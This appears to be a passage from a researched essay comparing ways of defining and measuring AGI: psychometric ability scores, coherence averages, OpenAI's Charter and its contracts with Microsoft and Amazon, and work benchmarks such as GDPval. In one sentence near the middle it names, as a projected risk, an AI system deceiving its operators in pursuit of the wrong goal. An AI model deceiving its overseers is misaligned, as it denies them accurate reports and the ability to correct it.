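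Much of the drop follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.03⁴, which is almost 100%. The second figure applies when a user can recognize a right answer and discard the rest, but an automated process that nobody checks has to succeed every time.

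These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Even so, 73% of the errors were in visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

### Where Gato falls

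Morris and colleagues did not rate Gato, so its place on their scale has to be inferred. Gato could count as narrow despite its 604 tasks, because the narrow column covers any clearly scoped set of tasks. The general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, and most of Gato's tasks were games, navigation in virtual rooms, or control of real and simulated bodies. Conversation and image captioning were closer to what Morris and colleagues had in mind, but Gato did both poorly.

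Gato also did badly on the metacognitive requirement, because demonstrations of new tasks in its prompt did not significantly help it. It could learn from new examples when engineers retrained it, but the engineers decided what it should learn, collected the examples and adjusted the weights. The chatbots that Morris and colleagues rated Emerging AGI could at least attempt an unfamiliar written task from instructions alone.

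Depth is harder to judge because Gato was mostly compared with other software. The exception is Atari, where it was compared with the average human player. If that player is a fair substitute for the median skilled player, Gato was Competent at the 23 games on which it reached human level. In conversation, it was Emerging at best.

The most reasonable overall rating for Gato is therefore Emerging Narrow AI, with Competent performance at some games. Someone who counted retraining as learning and judged Gato's conversation generously could argue for Emerging AGI. But the grid doesn't support a higher rating under any reading, despite Gato's unusual range of tasks and modalities.

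Gato would get more credit in one respect under Burnell and colleagues' framework, which counts control of a body as part of generation. Its profile would still have deep gaps, because its short context would severely handicap it on tests of memory and its replies were often factually wrong.

### The ten-ability AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The group included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Gato critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the score.

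Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory is a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The map has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it.

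Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each a maximum of 10 points. A system that earns all 100 points is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
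| Mathematics | Solve competition-level algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a series of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a full-length film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Identify which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
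| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total more than doubled GPT-4's, but almost all of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning, reading and writing, and handling images and sound. Neither model could form lasting memories. Both scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts. Earning those points requires an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions answered without web search.

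### How testers award the points

Each ability has several parts, and testers award points for passing thresholds, not in proportion to performance. For example, on-the-spot reasoning includes 4 points for induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples. Testers measure this with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test taker works out what completes a pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues used two private sets of these puzzles and averaged the system's percentile among people. An average below the 50th percentile earns nothing, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns 1 point, and anything higher earns 2. They ran the test once with the puzzles described in words and once with pictures, each worth up to 2 points. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points.

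These steps can hide progress. A model that improved from the 51st percentile to the 89th would gain nothing, while one that moved from the 49th to the 50th would gain a point. Visual perception has an even larger step, because a system gets 2 points for proficiency at one of five tasks and 4 for all five, with no score in between.

Other thresholds come from school exams, existing AI benchmarks and clinical tests. A system can earn both science points by getting top marks in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. It earns a point for adaptation by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. To test memory storage, the tester presents a story, a face or a procedure, gives the system about two days' worth of other experiences, and then asks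 about the original item in a new session.

Hendrycks and colleagues attach conditions to many of the thresholds. Meeting some is necessary but not sufficient for a point, and meeting others counts only if the system has not memorized the answers and still succeeds when testers reword the questions. They set no numerical threshold for some tasks. They intend the definition as a set of task descriptions that anyone can use with the best tests available, and they expect different graders to publish different estimates. This makes the definition harder to game than a fixed set of questions, but nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement when one grader awards 94 points and another awards 100.

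A score of 100 also requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Three points are for generating images and short videos, which people cannot do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents mastery of everything on the list, not just a college education. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

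The score leaves out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the sixteen broad abilities in an earlier account of CHC theory, including touch, smell, movement and motor coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded the physical ones to measure the mind separately from its sensors and limbs, so Gato would get no credit for controlling robots and simulated bodies. Nobody appears to have scored Gato, but its total would probably be close to zero. It might earn a point or two for speed, and little or nothing for its weak conversation and captions.

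### Scores for newer models

No score appears to have been published for any 2026 model. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also relies on the 2025 figures. The 57% therefore describes a model that OpenAI has since surpassed several times, not the current state of AI.

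Results on other tests suggest where newer models would gain. GPT-5 got no credit on the adaptation test, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as related to ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored highly on ARC-AGI-3, so it would probably earn the credit for adaptation, which is worth only one point. The errors on Humanity's First Exam suggest that vision remains a relative weakness, even if newer models would score better on it than GPT-5 did.

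The score for memory storage, worth up to 10 points, depends partly on the testing rules. Testers must turn off external tools, and Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of "capability contortions," in which a system uses a strength to work around a weakness. Their examples include feeding a model a long record of past events because it cannot remember them, and having it search for facts it cannot reliably recall. The language models that controlled a simulated humanoid in 2026 improved by keeping notes between attempts. Such a model might pass some of the memory tests if the grader counts its notes as part of the system, but it may score zero if the grader counts them as an external tool.

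Hendrycks and colleagues justify their caution by arguing that long records take a lot of computation, overload a model's attention and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. This is a claim about how well the workaround performs, so testers can check it directly by giving the system a task that lasts weeks. If a system with a notebook does the work as well as a person who remembers, its lack of internal memory matters little to an employer or to anyone worried about misuse.

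### Human tests on machines

Intelligence tests work for people partly because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will, on average, also do well on puzzles and arithmetic, so a psychologist can give a few short tests and draw reasonable conclusions about abilities the tests did not cover. GPT-5, by contrast, had full marks in mathematics and none for forming new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning tests, which predict a great deal about people, may not predict other abilities in AI systems. They weighted all ten abilities equally because they did not know which matter most in machines.

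*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that a score can accurately describe how a model did on a particular test without explaining the result or predicting performance elsewhere. To support a prediction, testers need results from new tasks of the kind they care about. They also need evidence that a test measures the same thing in different families of models. A model that solves a pattern puzzle by reasoning and another that has seen thousands of similar puzzles may get the same score but perform very differently on the next problem.

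Krakauer asks whether the abilities of AI models are correlated in the way human abilities are. He points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to the correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has. He collected results for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people.

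That measure misleadingly makes language models look more general than humans. Later models beat earlier ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will show a correlation across several years of releases. The models also share much of their training data, and developers work to improve the scores that Krakauer analyzed. None of this is true of a random sample of people. In a larger study of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "achievement" instead of intelligence.

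The pattern may also be changing. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models specialized for reasoning. The later group contained four models, so this is weak evidence. If the drop is real, a model's result on one kind of task will predict its results on others less well, and testers will need to measure more abilities separately.

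The psychometric approach has an advantage over an improvised list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their structure from a theory that predates the argument about AGI; a developer cannot quietly drop an ability after its model fails the test. But the paper also notes that covering ten areas does not show that a system can handle unfamiliar conditions. It faults the definition for leaving unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. The ten-ability score does not measure autonomy, which could distinguish AGI from a very good reference tool under some of the other definitions.

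### How an average hides a weakness

Adding up ten scores, each out of 10, is the same as averaging ten percentages, so a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

Another remedy is a different kind of average. The generalized mean is a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

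M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of abilities and s_i is the score for ability i, between 0 and 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, in which low scores count heavily. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product.

Consider a system with five abilities at 90% and five at 10%. Its arithmetic mean is (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 10, or 50%. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, which equals the square root of 0.09, or 30%. For the harmonic mean, the average of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 is about 5.56, and 1 divided by 5.56 is 18%. A system with all ten abilities at 50% gets the same result every time:

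| System | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p → 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five abilities at 90%, five at 10% | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| Ten abilities at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. Human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning uses working memory and learning uses long-term memory, and people with extreme imbalances tend to have difficulty functioning. Fourati did not want to choose a single value of p, so he averaged the results over all values from −1 to 1:

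Coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, with p running from −1 to 1

GPT-4 scores 7% on Fourati's measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati calculates GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the figure from Hendrycks and colleagues. The gap between 58% and 24% comes largely from GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would average 90% but score about 38% on Fourati's measure.

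The exact figure depends on the value used in place of zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. If the replacement were 1% instead, GPT-5's score would rise to about 36%. The tests cannot show which replacement is more accurate, because a zero only means that the model did not pass any of the thresholds.

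The score also depends on how testers group the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but failed one small part of it, adaptation. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the parts of that ability, the 70% fell to 19%, or to 5% if every part had equal weight. Splitting an ability into finer parts makes a zero more likely, and a zero sharply lowers these averages. Gato's task count similarly depended on grouping.

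Fourati points out that the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the coherence score, because percentages from different tests are not on the same scale. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 85% on the same test, but its coherence score could not have been above about 38% unless it had also acquired long-term memory.

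Fourati's criticism of the ordinary average is nevertheless sound, because a system could score 57% by being mediocre at everything or by being excellent at some things and incapable of others. The coherence score reflects this difference, but it also combines ten results into one, so readers need the full profile to see which ability is missing.

### When a weak ability limits danger

A weak ability limits danger when a harmful task requires it and nothing else can supply it. Suppose an attack on a computer network has five steps, all of which must succeed. A system with a 90% chance at four of the steps and a 10% chance at the fifth would succeed about 7% of the time, if the steps are independent. The weakest ability largely determines the risk in this case, and the average of the five chances, 74%, would greatly overstate it.

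The protection disappears if a person does the difficult step. With an accomplice who always succeeds at the fifth step, the chance of success rises from about 7% to 66%, although the system is no more capable. Software that stores notes or checks for errors can have the same effect. GPT-5's lack of long-term memory might have prevented it from running a month-long operation alone, but it would hardly have hindered someone who wanted help with a single difficult step.

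In other cases one strong ability is enough. The generalized mean can also reflect this, because M_p approaches the highest score as p becomes very large and the lowest as p becomes very negative. For the system with five abilities at 90% and five at 10%, the result can fall anywhere between 10% and 90%, depending on p. Fourati's range for p, from −1 to 1, is suitable for assessing whether a system is balanced, but it would be a poor choice for measuring a danger that depends on one exceptional skill.

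Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this distinction by listing several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. These include "pandemic AI," which could design and produce dangerous new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI," which could carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither would need abilities such as judging rhymes or remembering a film. Astra reached OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity because of its hacking ability, and a low score for auditory processing would not have made it safer.

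Unreliability also reduces a model's usefulness more than its danger. A hospital needs a system that gives the right dose every time, but someone trying to break into a server may need only one success in a hundred attempts, provided the failures go undetected. The gap that Kelly and colleagues measured between succeeding once and succeeding every time could therefore keep a model out of hospitals but do little to stop a persistent attacker.

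A higher rating may reduce one danger and increase another. The Claude model that brought a toddler a knife in a simulation had misunderstood its surroundings, and better perception would have made it safer. Morris and colleagues expect mistakes in carrying out tasks to become less of a concern at the Expert level, but mass job losses to become more likely. They place many of the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, at the two highest levels.

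Burnell and colleagues add that capability scores do not measure a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks. They also acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance. A system with a low score for social cognition might be unable to manipulate people, or it might succeed with a few tricks that the test did not cover. Testers would have to measure manipulation directly to find out.

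## Economic value as the test

The ten-ability score gives hearing and mathematics equal weight, although employers pay far more for mathematics. OpenAI's definition of AGI counts an ability only if it is useful in work that people will pay for. The company's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition makes autonomy a separate condition and also covers depth ("outperform humans") and breadth ("most economically valuable work").

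OpenAI published no test with the definition. "Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the average worker or better than the best one, and "most" could refer to several quantities.

### What "most" means

Imagine a list of every task that employers pay people to do. Give each task i a weight w_i, and let x_i be 1 if the system outperforms people at that task and 0 if it does not. The share of work at which the system outperforms people is then:

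S = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i

"Most" presumably means that S is greater than one half, but the Charter does not specify the weights. Tasks could be weighted equally, so that S is a share of tasks, or by the hours people spend on them or the wages people earn from them.

The choice can decide the result. Consider an invented economy with five occupations and a system that outperforms people at everything lawyers and software developers do, but at nothing else:

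| Occupation | Tasks | Hours per week | Hourly wage | Total weekly wages | System outperforms people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 30 | 100 | $120 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Software developers | 30 | 200 | $70 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Nurses | 20 | 200 | $40 | $8,000 | No |
| Drivers | 10 | 200 | $25 | $5,000 | No |
| Cleaners | 10 | 300 | $20 | $6,000 | No |

The system is AGI if measured by the share of tasks it does better than people (60%) or the share of wages earned by work it does better (58%), but not if measured by the share of occupations (40%) or hours (30%) it covers.

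Counting by occupation requires a second threshold because jobs combine different tasks. A system might write better notes than a nurse but be unable to lift a patient, so the definition has to specify what share of a nurse's tasks the system must do before nursing counts as a job it can perform.

Using wages as the measure creates a different problem because automation changes them. Suppose the system becomes so cheap that lawyers and developers can charge only $20 an hour. If their hours stay the same, their share of all wages falls from 58% to 24%, and the system no longer qualifies as AGI even though its abilities have not changed. Using wages from a fixed year would avoid this.

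Whether physical work counts matters even more. If the definition left out nurses, drivers and cleaners because much of their work is physical, the system would score 100% by every measure. The Charter does not exclude physical work, and the ordinary meaning of "economically valuable work" includes it. But people often narrow the definition when they repeat it. Fortune (2025), for example, describes OpenAI's standard as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human. This version leaves out manual labor and lets a system qualify by matching people rather than outperforming them.

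Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, uses an explicitly narrow definition of AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. By this standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI in November 2026.

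### The promise to stop competing

The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race, with no time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

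This trigger depends on a forecast, so it could apply up to two years before AGI existed, while there was still time to change course. That is a great advantage over most other triggers in use, because a rule that applies only once someone has built AGI can't prevent a race to build it.

The Charter does not say who would estimate the odds of success or decide whether a rival is safety-conscious. OpenAI would presumably make both judgments, although it would have to give up its own lead if it decided in the rival's favor. A forecaster would also need to know what counts as success, which the Charter's definition of AGI does not specify.

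The trigger also works poorly for a race with several close competitors. Suppose three safety-conscious rivals each have a 30% chance of building AGI within two years. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But no single project has better-than-even odds, so none meets the suggested condition, even though this is the kind of race OpenAI was worried about.

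The commitment applies only if another project is close to building AGI "before we do", meaning before OpenAI. If Greg Brockman was right in September 2026 that OpenAI had already reached AGI, no rival can now get there first, and the commitment can no longer apply. The vagueness of the definition therefore makes it unclear whether the commitment can still apply.

### "Our principles" and the status of the Charter

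On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not contain this promise. It keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI. Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

The closest equivalent to the old promise is in the section on resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it continues its work. This goes further than the Charter in one respect, because OpenAI might delay its work even when no rival is ahead. But Altman gives no odds, time limit or other condition for when such a period would begin, and collaborating with a competitor is a much smaller concession than ceasing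 to compete with it and helping it instead.

Euronews (2026) described the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside, and noted that the company was competing heavily with rivals including Anthropic. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) found a broader shift in emphasis, from the long-term risks of AGI to the distribution of power and wealth from existing AI.

Euronews is right about the new document, but OpenAI does not appear to have repealed the Charter. It was still on the company's website in June 2026, including the promise to assist a rival. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still treated the Charter's definition as OpenAI's current one in an article on Astra's test results. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but "Our principles" does not mention the Charter or explain why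 the promise to assist a rival is missing.

The promise therefore remains public, but it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by it. The Charter is a unilateral statement and includes no way for outsiders to enforce the commitment. A rival that believed it had met the condition could ask OpenAI for help, but the Charter contains no procedure for resolving a refusal.

### How AGI limited Microsoft's rights

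OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave AGI much more definite consequences. In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but thought that building a product would distract it from research, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI. By October 2025, according to Fortune, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into the company.

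OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached that limit, and Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, reports that the decision belonged to its board. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using existing models but might lose access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

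The undisclosed 2023 agreement added a profit test of about $100 billion, the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The threshold therefore seems to have been based on what OpenAI owed them rather than on a level of machine intelligence. Under this test, Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

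Reports differ on how the profit test related to the Charter's definition. The account that Willison quotes defines AGI as the ability to generate the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an extra requirement, on top of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. Ticong describes a declaration by the board and a profitability threshold as alternatives, either of which could end Microsoft's access. If the profit test was compulsory, it protected Microsoft from an early declaration, but if it was an alternative, the board could still declare AGI while OpenAI was losing money.

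A compulsory profit test would probably have delayed AGI, in the contractual sense, for many years. When The Decoder reported on the test, OpenAI was operating at a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would have had difficulty proving that its technology could earn $100 billion.

The October 2025 agreement, which introduced the expert panel, also greatly reduced what Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its revenue share, its access to research methods, and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to selling access to it through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft also gained a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and permission to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

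These terms did not change with OpenAI's next big funding round. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that nothing announced that day changed their agreement. In a passage quoted by Willison, they confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The companies did not publish the definition.

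Two months later, on the day after Altman published "Our principles," the companies removed the remaining consequences. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's license to its models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue, up to a total cap, but the payments would no longer depend on technical progress. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. The announcement does not mention AGI, but these terms strongly suggest that the clause has ended.

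| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The Charter's definition was the only public one | OpenAI's board | Microsoft could lose rights to later technology |
| 2023 agreement | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, alone or with another test | Reports differ on whether the board could act without the profit test | The same |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declared, and an expert panel verified | Revenue share, research access and exclusivity would end |
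| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

### Why the AGI clause was not a safety trigger

None of the published terms would have required anyone to test an AGI system for dangerous abilities, delay its release or inform a government. The clause determined who could use the technology and who received money from it. Its only reference to safety was in the October 2025 terms, under which Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails." The announcement did not describe these guardrails.

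The original clause arguably served safety indirectly, by keeping AGI out of a commercial license and leaving control with a board that, under the Charter, owed its primary duty to humanity. That could have mattered if Microsoft had wanted to sell a system that the board considered unsafe. But the board would also have been free to sell the system to someone else, and the clause would not have made the system safer.

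The compute thresholds in the 2025 agreement limited the size of some of Microsoft's models, as a safety rule might, but their likely purpose was to protect OpenAI's lead. The companies set the thresholds significantly above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, and the thresholds would stop applying once OpenAI declared AGI, when a safety limit would be needed most.

OpenAI's financial incentives would also have made a declaration of AGI unreliable as a safety trigger. The company had a financial reason to declare AGI early, but if a declaration had required expensive testing or a delay, it would have had a reason to put the declaration off. An independent panel would help with either problem only if it had a clear test to apply.

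### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

An Amazon investment in OpenAI may also depend on AGI. In February 2026, The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported on negotiations over Amazon's share of a new funding round. According to The Standard's summary of the report, Amazon would pay $15 billion at the start and $35 billion more if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

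The final agreement has the same two amounts and a similar structure. GeekWire found in the companies' filings with the US securities regulator that Amazon may buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time but must buy them after an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event." Amazon has five business days to buy the shares after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the public version of the filing omits the definition of that event. Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028 if neither event has happened.

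Altman appeared to deny that AGI was involved. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC, and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon agreement has no AGI clause like Microsoft's. But the reported condition would require Amazon to pay when OpenAI reached AGI, not end the deal, so Altman's remark is consistent with the agreement having such a condition or not.

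No other investment in the round is more clearly tied to AGI. SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to invest $30 billion, and The Standard describes their payments as three installments during the year without mentioning AGI. If Amazon's undisclosed milestone does concern AGI, OpenAI would receive $35 billion in new investment for reaching it, so who decides whether OpenAI has reached it would matter as much as it did in the Microsoft agreement.

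### GDPval

While the contracts relied on undefined or secret tests, OpenAI's researchers were developing a public measure of economically valuable work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within these sectors, the researchers selected the mostly digital occupations that paid the most in total wages.

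The researchers had a language model classify each task in a US government database as digital or non-digital. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after adjusting for each task's relevance, importance and frequency. Up to 40% of a job could therefore be non-digital, such as physical work, but the test includes only tasks that can be done on a computer. A model could beat every professional on the nursing tasks and still be unable to do most of the work on a hospital ward.

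Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer using a price list and international health standards. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks.

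Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the human's. The published results use 220 tasks, five from each occupation, so each occupation has the same weight regardless of its number of workers or total wages.

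When GDPval appeared in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6%. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research group Epoch AI.

Under the Charter's definition, only wins should count, because a model that ties with an expert does not "outperform" them. GPT-5.2, which is slightly weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 71% with ties included but won only 50% of comparisons, exactly on the boundary of "most." GPT-5.2 Pro won more than half even without ties, so a model was already beating experts more often than not on GDPval's tasks in early 2026.

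This does not show that GPT-5.2 Pro met the Charter's definition. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, but these are only about 5% of the 831 occupations in the wage data that Patwardhan and colleagues used. The researchers also excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. Each request contains everything the AI needs, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. When the researchers removed some of the context, performance fell.

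OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as EconoTimes pointed out. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on the public GDPval tasks and found that it took 24 steps per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Brand and Burnham explain that Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge to compare models with one another, so its version of the test cannot measure a success rate against human professionals.

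OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports other tests of professional work. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. Its AutomationBench score was more than double that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. A single figure for "economically valuable work" would depend heavily on which of these tests it included.

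### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected jobs that clients had already paid for. The group came from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, representing more than 6,000 hours of labor worth over $140,000. That averages about $600 per project.

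The projects came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. An AI receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce a complete result. In one project, it makes a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. In another, it arranges "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

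The best agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, or 38 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports these results:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.2% |

These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the best models could do by December 2026. Some of the increase came from better test conditions. Each new model had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, while a second AI agent acted as a critical client and sent unsatisfactory work back for revision. Brand and Burnham note that the original tests had a one-hour limit and little suitable software.

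An AI system can complete a project acceptably without doing it profitably. The testers allowed Fable 5 to use up to $150 of computing per project. If it had used the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at its 15.8% success rate, more than the average price of the work. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished before reaching the limit, but a business would also have to pay someone to identify the roughly one in six results that were acceptable.

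That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about the overall success of earlier models. But the AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who opened the 3D file would notice the flaws immediately, but an AI judge that couldn't operate the software well might not.

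### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests compare AI work with that of paid professionals. Brand and Burnham give two reasons for the low score on the index. Its projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval, and most require visual or audio work, which models do less well than text.

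The difference in length probably explains less than it seems to. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the long ones and perhaps slightly better. Current models can finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as coding or digital art, but fail at jobs that take people less time, such as transcribing music. This evidence covers only projects in the index, but it suggests that the kind of work matters more than the number of hours.

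Where the tasks come from also affects what each test covers, and neither test represents the whole economy. GDPval uses tasks written by experts across many occupations, and most of the results are documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers could complete without knowing much about the client's business and that judges could evaluate by looking or listening. It therefore contains a lot of design and animation and little of the research and writing that dominate GDPval.

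Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on either would not mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents.

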